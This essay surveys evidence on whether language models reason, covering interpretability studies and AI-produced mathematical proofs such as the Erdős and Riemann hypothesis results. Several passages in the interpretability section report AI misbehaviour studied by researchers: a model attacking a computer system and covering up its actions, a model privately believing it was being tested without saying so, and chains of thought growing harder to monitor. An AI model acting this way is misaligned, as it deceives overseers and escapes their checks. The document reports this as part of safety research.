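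*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the finding to seven language models, all of which formed similar internal representations of the board when trained on the game. The result is also relevant to Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, because the models learned about the board only from strings of symbols. Bender and Koller could reply that an Othello position is a formal structure, and that knowing it is very different from knowing what a bear is.

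Keyon Vafa and colleagues raised a more practical doubt in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They argued that a model's picture of the world should affect how it generalises from a small amount of new information. A model that relies on a representation of the board should apply what it learns about one position to the same position reached by different moves. Their Othello models instead tended to treat positions alike when the same next moves were legal, even if the boards differed. A probe can find a full board inside a model without showing that the model uses it for anything except choosing the next move.

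The same study tested a model trained to predict the orbits of planets. It predicted them very accurately, but when the researchers trained it further to give the force on each planet, it didn't arrive at Newton's law of gravity. They searched for a formula that matched its answers and got one that made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure persists in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens, and investigates how a model's built-in preferences affect which physics it learns.

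This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't show which laws, if any, a model has learned, but weaker evidence that the model learned nothing general. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The model may likewise have learned a general pattern in the orbits, rather than merely memorising them, without learning about the forces behind them. Nothing in its original training rewarded it for finding those forces.

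### From Dallas to Austin

Commercial models are far too large for anyone to describe neuron by neuron, and many of their neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team addressed this by training a substitute for parts of a model. The substitute is built from units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, an attribution graph shows which features are active and how strongly each one influences the others. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open models and described the graphs as a partial record of the model's steps.

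Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" led to "Austin". The model could instead have learned a shortcut linking "Dallas" directly to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

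The Sacramento result is hard to explain if the model went straight from Dallas to Austin. It shows that an intermediate conclusion, which appeared nowhere in the prompt or the answer, helped determine the output. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model used the shortcut and the two-step route in parallel. *ADAG* (2026) reports that researchers have found very similar two-step circuits in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and in another closed model, though people had to interpret those graphs by hand, a step ADAG tries to automate.

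*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical study, uses a richer example from the same research. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. The model had to choose what else to ask her about. It activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and asked about disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder. The model had evidently represented two competing diagnoses without writing down either.

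When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the total was around 92, while another used the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. A number near 92 that ends in 5 is almost certainly 95, which was the model's answer. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. It had probably learned that explanation from text written by people and developed its actual method during training, with little to connect the two. The researchers could compare the model's explanation with a separate record of its computation, which tests of written steps seldom allow.

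We can't tell from these cases how often models work in this orderly way. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were ones where the method had succeeded. The graphs also describe the substitute model, which only approximates the original, so each explanation has to be tested separately by intervening on the original.

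On the other three-quarters of the prompts, the model may be reasoning in an orderly way that the tools can't yet detect, or it may be doing something messier. If graphs are easiest to read when a model is doing something orderly, the published examples will make models look more orderly than they are.

### Symbols or rules of thumb?

According to an old argument in cognitive science, abstract thought needs symbols. To follow a rule such as "the third word repeats the first", one has to treat "first" as a slot that any word can fill. Critics of neural networks have long doubted that a network could learn to do this, and the dispute over shuffled alphabets was partly about whether it could.

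Yang, Campbell and colleagues, including Taylor Webb from that dispute, reported in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) that Llama3-70B does something close to it. If a prompt contains the invented sequences "fop wug fop" and "dax mip dax", followed by "lun tez", the model should continue with "lun". Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of the transformer's attention heads.

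1. In the early layers, some heads convert each word into a role based on its relation to the others, so "lun" becomes A and "tez" becomes B.
2. In the middle layers, other heads continue the pattern of roles. After A, B comes A.
3. In the later layers, a third group finds the word that currently fills role A, which is "lun".

The second stage works with roles, regardless of which words fill them. This is much closer to applying a rule than to recalling a phrase, and it is evidence against Højer's view that reasoning-like output reflects statistical regularities and not a logical mechanism. The heads may be one more regularity learned from data, as Højer could answer, but a regularity that applies to any word in the slot does what a rule does. The better objection is that the patterns are short and simple, so finding role-handling heads in this task doesn't show that a model uses the same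 heads to prove a theorem.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, a follow-up from November 2026, describes how such heads emerge in networks trained from scratch on a similar task. Networks that saw only a small vocabulary and few rules first solved the task with simple statistics about the words. With further training they developed the symbolic mechanism, much as Nanda's network had moved from memory to a method. Both sides of the old argument could therefore have been right about the same network at different points in its training.

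*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concludes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and push the model towards certain answers. One neuron in the study pushes towards "5", "05" and "005", and the study classifies it as responding to results of that form or to results between 4 and 6. No single neuron does the sum, but the model usually gets the right answer when enough of them push towards it.

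This account differs less from an algorithm than the names suggest. Claude's two pathways for 36 + 59 are also rules of thumb, one about size and one about the last digit. According to McCracken, even the network that adds modulo 113 combines neurons that each narrow down the answer. Together, those neurons get practically every sum right, whereas a collection of rules built from whatever was common in the training data may have gaps. We would expect those gaps to appear on unfamiliar problems, and GPT-4's poor score on base-9 addition is the kind of result one would produce. Perturbation tests find where a method fails and circuit studies can explain why, so they are most useful together.

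### What would count as a reasoning circuit?

A behaviour often has more than one circuit behind it, though people on both sides talk about "the circuit". On the Dallas prompt, the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route, and the 2023 study of linear representations in Othello models found hints that several circuits predict legal moves near the end of a game. Deleting one circuit may therefore change little, because another takes over. It is also a mistake to assume that one orderly circuit accounts for the whole behaviour.

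Researchers also haven't agreed on what to look for. Someone who defines reasoning as a search would look for a circuit that chooses each step based on the last and determines when to stop. For someone in the symbolic tradition, slots that any content can fill may be enough. The Dallas circuit and the heads in Llama each meet part of one definition and fail another. The Dallas circuit reaches an intermediate conclusion but always takes two steps, and the heads in Llama handle roles without searching for anything.

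Unless both sides agree in advance on what counts as reasoning, almost any finding can support either one. An enthusiast can call the Texas features a step of reasoning, while a sceptic can call them two associations in a row. Before examining the network, they could agree that a model reasons about geography if swapping the state changes the answer correctly for 45 of the 50 states, including ones whose capitals the model rarely mentions. This test would settle a much smaller question than whether the model reasons, but both sides would know what the result meant.

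### Why the leading teams changed course

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains why Anthropic's team moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. The team had planned to break networks into interpretable components and describe how they interact, but a complete account proved difficult. Lindsey says safety work needs results sooner, within about 6 to 18 months. For instance, investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it attacked a real computer system or tried to cover up something it had done.

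Lindsey's other main reason is that evidence from inside the network becomes more valuable, even if it is incomplete, as models do more of their work without writing it out, because their text then tells us less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

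Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar choice a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and other colleagues described how they had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical problems and measure whether their methods helped. Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, was best known for fully explaining a small network, but he no longer thought this was the best way to approach large ones.

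Much of the newer work translates a model's activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in text and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description that leaves out too much makes the reconstruction worse, so training pushes the first copy to include what the second needs. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

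These descriptions share a weakness with chains of thought. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or that a person would understand correctly. The two copies could in principle develop a code that reads well but misleads people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main cases with other methods. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

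Another 2026 tool from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), it revealed a small "workspace" of concepts that a model can put into words and uses for multi-step reasoning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a preliminary version that finds these intermediate results more reliably. If the finding holds up, researchers could look for steps like "Texas" across thousands of prompts without drawing a graph for each one. That would address much of the complaint about hand-picked examples, but it would show only which steps a model took, not how it got from one to the next.

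In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the start-up Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled. The best-known example was a neuron in an old image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape that the two have in common. After ordinary improvements to that model's design, he found that at least 99 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, and he believes that most neurons in much larger language models can be interpreted too.

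He calls this a working hypothesis, but Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the leading models' workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since a person can know most of the words in a language and have read very few of its books.

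## Why did new mathematics persuade people whom tests had not?

Interpretability researchers can explain only a small part of what goes on inside a large model, but mathematical proofs are evidence that doesn't depend on such an explanation. Anyone with enough training can check a proof without knowing how the system found it, and if nobody had proved the theorem before, the system can't have memorised the proof. AI systems began to produce such proofs in 2025, and by the end of 2026 they had helped settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

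### What makes an open problem a good test

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes problems that were unsolved when listed, but whose solutions a computer program can check. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square grid with 668 rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A program can check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are far too many possible grids to find a correct one by luck.

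A system that only recites or guesses will almost never solve a problem that every mathematician who tried it has failed to solve, so a correct solution is strong evidence that the system reasons. But failing to solve it is almost no evidence that the system can't reason, because those mathematicians can reason and they failed too.

An announcement that an AI system has solved an open problem can still mislead, and mathematicians learned to ask five questions about it.

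- Is the proof correct?
- Is the result really absent from the literature?
- How much did people contribute?
- How hard was the problem, and had anyone seriously tried it?
- How many other attempts failed?

### The Olympiad and the Erdős correction

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The contest awards points for written proofs, so a right answer with a bad argument earns little. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, both critics of AI claims, wrote that successful scientists may list such a medal "on their CVs all their lives", according to Quanta Magazine.

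The problems were new, which removed most of the worry about contamination. But the contest was still an exam whose setters knew the answers. A gifted teenager could solve each problem in a few hours, and past papers describe many of the tricks.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of any solutions, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions already published. Weil deleted the post, and Sébastien Bubeck, who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that the model had only found existing solutions.

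The episode made the second question standard. It also showed how easily a solution can go unnoticed. Scientific American reports that Google's Gemini found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that had settled Erdős problem 1089 without the author realising it. When researchers ran an agent built on Gemini over 700 problems that the site listed as open, it found solutions to 13. Nine of these problems already had published solutions, and the agent's solutions to the other four seemed to be new. The researchers concluded that all 13 had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

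Finding an old solution is closer to retrieval than to proof, though it can take some skill to see that a remark about something else answers the question. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that it was a mistake to call these models "just a search engine". A model had once or twice pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

### The unit distance problem

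Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has 4 neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2n pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, each point away from the edge has 12 such neighbours, because a neighbour can be 5 steps away along a grid line, or 3 steps one way and 4 at right angles (3² + 4² = 5²). That gives about 6n pairs. Finer grids can give more pairs per point, but the number grows very slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

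On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The result avoided the weaknesses of the earlier Erdős announcement. The problem was famous, so mathematicians would almost certainly have noticed a published solution, and strong mathematicians had worked on it for decades. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

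Other people could also use the proof. Within weeks, mathematicians had substantially improved the model's result. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that researchers adapted the core technique and disproved another major conjecture in a week. A proof found by accident would be unlikely to contain a method that works elsewhere. But a single success couldn't show how often the model failed.

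### 372 problems out of 4,000

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

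Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the release in its first days. By OpenAI's account, the model had fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems in the release and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. This amounts to complete solutions for about 6 per cent of all the problems it was given. OpenAI had already withdrawn three papers that shared a sign error and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics.

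How much the failures matter depends on how easily a correct answer can be guessed. A system that guessed on 4,000 yes-or-no questions would get about 2,000 right, so a list of its successes would be meaningless without the failures. Guessing at 4,000 long proofs would produce no correct ones, so the model's successes still count as evidence despite its 3,600 or so failures. The failures do show that the model is unreliable on open problems, as are mathematicians and other models.

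What people contributed is harder to judge. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained useful hints. The mathematician Henry Wilton complained, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), that OpenAI had not shared how it selected the problems or how often the model failed. The figure of 4,000 gives a partial idea of how often the model failed, but doesn't explain how OpenAI selected the problems.

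Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* addresses both by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI in 2025, chose 68 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty. A model has to settle each one without help, in a form that a computer can check, for at most $300. GPT-6 Astra settled only two, or 3 per cent, but nobody was known to have solved any of the 68 when Bloom chose them.

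### What Lean checks

A referee may need months to check a long proof and can still miss an error. In a formal proof, a computer has checked every step down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians. People once had to translate proofs into its language by hand, but AI systems now do much of that work. The Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, Hales's own subject, took about 20 years of human labour to formalise. In 2026 Anthropic's models produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

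Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the mathematician had in mind. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explains this limit on his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the theorem is false if someone states it for all natural numbers, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement.

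A mistake that makes a statement too easy is worse. Take the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. Here is an invented attempt to formalise it:

- For every number N there is a number p such that, if p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime.

This looks about right, but the "if" should be an "and". As written, you can always choose p = 0. Zero is never greater than N, so the condition is never met and the statement is true. Lean would accept this two-line proof, even though it has nothing to do with twin primes.

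People therefore have to read the formal statement and every definition behind it, which can be a lot of work. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

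About 45 per cent of OpenAI's October papers came with some Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper, for instance, presents a proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, while its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" may assume it does. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

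A formal proof can also differ from the written one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and released a written proof and a formal one in Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the two proofs don't correspond. A theorem can be formally proved while the written argument for it still has a gap.

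The checker itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. An out-of-date version of a second, independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. De Moura, Lean's creator, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the report. His *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes how users can now recheck a proof with four additional kernels, all of which a false proof would also have to pass. One of the four comes with a mathematical proof that it is consistent.

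### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at certain points, and the interesting ones all lie in a vertical strip of the plane between 0 and 1. Riemann thought it very probable that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. If they do, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

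On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of a more general version. He had worked on it with Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code without a paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Volunteers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code and several independent checkers accepted the proof. It was hardly in doubt that the code proved the right statement, because experts had already written the hypothesis into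 Mathlib, Lean's main library, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that version.

No AI result has done better than this proof on correctness, novelty and difficulty, but the human contribution is much harder to measure than in the October release. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's account of months of repeated work in which an expert guided Claude. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore better evidence of what a specialist and a model can do together than of what a model can do alone. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, hasn't decided who should get the money. The institute's president told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news digest *Math*.

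No one yet understands the proof either. Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected that extracting the proof's ideas would take years. Mathematicians therefore can't yet say which parts of the proof are original, but their lack of understanding doesn't weaken the evidence that the theorem is true.

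Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the general version without AI, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted it on the same day. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading it for months.

### Do the models mainly find counterexamples?

Someone could discount the results by supposing that AI is mostly good at finding counterexamples. A computer can sometimes find a counterexample without reasoning, by trying millions of cases, but a general proof has to cover infinitely many.

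Djbinder tested this idea in December in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than in the years 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

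Leech and colleagues got a similar figure for the October release, where 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples. The two counts overlap, so they don't confirm each other independently. How often papers mention a problem also measures its fame, not its difficulty. But both counts go against the idea, which was already weaker than it looked. The unit distance result was a counterexample, and mathematicians valued it for the ideas needed to construct it.

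### How mathematicians reacted

Proofs and Prompts, a mathematics blog, began collecting signed reactions two days after the October release. Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu saw "almost all the major open problems in my field" in the section on group theory. Wilton called the release "a tsunami that we have no time to prepare for". Nicholas Williams was sad that solving problems might no longer be what distinguishes a mathematician, and Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would lose the incentive to spend years learning the subject.

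Some of the opposition was organised. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) compared this to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. When students at Caltech planned an event to attack open problems with AI, about 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it and about 2,000 people applied to take part, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The organisers then changed the aim to finding better proofs of old results.

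These critics objected to how the companies behaved and to what would become of their own profession, but they hardly disputed that the systems can do mathematics. Even in his harshest passage, Wilton assumed that the systems reason, complaining that OpenAI's models "learned to reason by copying the very reasoning" that mathematicians had published for free. But this was a passing remark rather than a considered judgement on what reasoning is, and the blog's contributors were volunteers, not a representative sample.

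Specialists in formal proof were more measured. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI "has become remarkably good at proving theorems" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, a post that mainly warns against formalising everything in a hurry. Quanta Magazine quotes Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, as saying that the models are changing mathematical research dramatically. Mathematicians had never reacted this way to benchmark scores, which came from tests that somebody else had designed. Wu and Alon could judge the new results against problems that they or their colleagues had failed to solve.

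### Could the models still be retrieving?

Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval can hold even if a model hasn't memorised the whole proof. The strongest version of the argument goes like this. Most of the techniques a new proof needs are already in print. A mathematician knows a few fields well, but a model has trained on all of them, so it can combine techniques in ways no single person would have considered. Because a proof is either right or wrong, developers can reward a model for combinations that work until it becomes very good at producing them. And with 4,000 problems to try, some will happen to be solvable with a technique from another field.

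Roman Sauer's reaction to the October release fits this account. Sauer found his favourite trick, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model had certainly taken the trick from the literature, yet Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and wrote that he was stunned.

The same release contains a proof that is harder to reconcile with that hypothesis. It establishes a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real parts between 1/8 and 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin region at each edge of the critical strip, and these regions narrow with height. The result limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the full Riemann hypothesis would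 limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, these limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

The model can't have retrieved this proof as a whole, because the theorem had not been proved before. It probably didn't follow an outline that experts already had in mind either. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, described the theorem as one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

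The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, and Leech and colleagues repeat one verdict on its originality, "nothing much", with a question mark. So the model may well have retrieved both methods, but it can't have retrieved the link between them, since the methods had not been compatible before. The paper also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting the numbers that remain after one removes multiples of certain primes.

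Kambhampati could reply that the model retrieved each small step of the link by imitating similar steps elsewhere. The difficulty with this reply is that the paper is 199 pages long. If we suppose that it contains 4,000 steps and that imitation gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of a proof without errors is about 3 in 10¹⁸. At 99.9 per cent it is about 2 per cent. Imitation could produce the paper only if it was almost perfect, or if something detected the bad steps and replaced them. Nwadike and colleagues call a process search if it proposes steps, rejects the ones that don't follow and continues until it reaches the goal, and they define reasoning as search.

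Retrieval can explain this proof only if "retrieval" includes a reliable way of telling valid steps from invalid ones, and then it is hard to say how it differs from reasoning. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model rejected invalid steps within one long chain of thought or the company ran many attempts and kept the best. OpenAI has said that this result didn't come from its standard procedure, so we can't use the three-hour average to judge how much work it took. The company could settle part of the question by publishing the raw text and searching its training data for anything close to the new sieve.

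It is also unclear how well models can reason in other subjects, although the results in mathematics make it more plausible that they can. Unlike most work, a proof can be trusted by people who don't trust its author. No equivalent of Lean can check a diagnosis or a proposed change in tax policy, and developers have no equally reliable signal to train on. Melanie Mitchell's worry about systems that are right for the wrong reasons is more serious in these subjects, because people will often have to rely on the reasons.

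Mathematicians also disagree about what counts as a new idea. They do a good deal of admired work by combining known methods in ways nobody had thought of, and by that standard the models have produced new ideas. Inventing a concept that changes what people study is much rarer. Williams pointed out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be, and answers to questions that people had already asked offer little evidence about whether models can do this.

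## Who accepts which evidence, and did anyone move the goalposts?

Mathematicians can judge AI systems by their proofs, but researchers in other fields don't. Two surveys show how divided those researchers were before the proofs of 2026 appeared.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on language software, a field called natural language processing (NLP), about its controversies in May and June 2022. Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67 per cent for models that also learn from images or other data. Only 36 per cent agreed that text-only benchmarks could measure understanding, even in principle. At least one respondent in seven therefore thought that a model could learn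 to understand language from text, but that text-only benchmarks could not measure that understanding.

The statement was about what some model could do, not about GPT-3, and the researchers deliberately left "understand" undefined. Their 327 respondents were about 5 per cent of the people eligible. Americans were overrepresented and agreed more often (61 per cent) than Europeans (31 per cent), so 51 per cent may be too high for the field as a whole. Respondents also guessed that 47 per cent of their colleagues would believe that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17 per cent did.

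Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers from a wider range of fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 83 per cent considered reasoning, defined as logical inference, a criterion of intelligence. It was also the ability they most often said current systems lacked (59 per cent). Only 29 per cent agreed that the systems were intelligent, and more respondents called ants intelligent than called language models intelligent.

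Opinions varied with age and field. About 56 per cent of students thought the systems were intelligent, while 77 per cent of senior researchers thought they were not. Among computational linguists, 86 per cent thought they were not, compared with about 55 per cent of cognitive scientists. The 16.2 per cent of respondents who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely to think it already existed. They may have chosen that goal because they were optimistic, or become optimistic by working on it.

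The respondents were volunteers, mostly academics in Europe and North America. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped just before the questions about what intelligence is. An unticked box is ambiguous, because someone who didn't tick "reasoning" as lacking may have been unsure. The survey ran while reasoning models were new, with OpenAI announcing o3 halfway through, so it's a poor guide to what the same people would say after the mathematical results of 2026.

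### What persuades each community

The table gives tendencies, to which there are plenty of individual exceptions.

| Community | Evidence that tends to persuade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Rising scores and finished work | They want systems that do useful things, by whatever means |
| Linguists | Sentence pairs that separate grammar and meaning from word association | They want to explain what knowing a language involves |
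| Cognitive scientists | Altered problems given to people and models, with a comparison of their mistakes | They want to know how a mind gets its answers |
| Planning researchers | Plans that a program has checked, on problems of increasing size | They already have software that plans quickly and correctly |
| Philosophers | Arguments about what reasoning requires, on which they disagree | They want a concept that also fits minds unlike ours |
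| Mathematicians | Correct proofs of hard theorems, preferably with ideas they can reuse | They want to know what is true and why |

One result can therefore satisfy some of these people and not others, even if they agree on every number. When o1-preview solved nearly all of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, a developer could see a huge advance on GPT-4. A cognitive scientist would look at how far its score fell when the names changed. A planning researcher would also ask why anyone should pay for a model that is sometimes wrong when a free program is always right.

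A person moves the goalposts by changing their own criterion after a machine has met it, so differences like these don't show that anyone is being unfair.

### When is it fair to change the test?

The complaint about moving goalposts is much older than language models. Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, describes how critics responded to each new achievement, such as good play at checkers, by saying that it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summarized the pattern by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. People now call this pattern the AI effect.

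Sometimes the critics were right to change their minds about the test. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining about 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess. The sensible conclusion was that chess takes less general intelligence than Hofstadter had supposed.

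It helps to separate three kinds of change:

- **Replacing a test that shortcuts can beat.** Niven and Kao did this when they balanced the cue words in an argument test and BERT's score fell to chance.
- **Adding a condition after a system passes.** The system got the answers right, but now it must also be fast, cheap or reliable.
- **Moving from "it cannot" to "it does so in the wrong way".** This replaces a definition of reasoning based on results with one based on process.

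Any of these can be a fair revision or an evasion. One way to tell is to check whether the critic stated the new condition before the system met the old one. Every system has some weakness, and a critic can easily decide afterwards that it was what mattered all along.

Another check is whether the critic would have counted a failure on the old test as evidence. If so, a pass must count too. This follows from the arithmetic of probability, where R means that the system reasons:

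P(R) = P(pass) × P(R | pass) + P(fail) × P(R | fail)

Suppose a critic thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a system reasons and a 20 per cent chance that it will pass some test. If a failure would lower the first estimate to 25 per cent, a pass must raise it to 50 per cent, because 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 30. The critic can't count a failure as evidence against reasoning but dismiss a pass as meaningless. Likewise, an enthusiast who would have counted a pass as evidence for reasoning must become less confident after a failure.

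A critic can justifiably reject a test they once accepted if somebody discovers that it has a shortcut, because that is new information about what passing shows. But this takes an experiment like Niven and Kao's, since a machine passing the test doesn't by itself prove that the test was bad.

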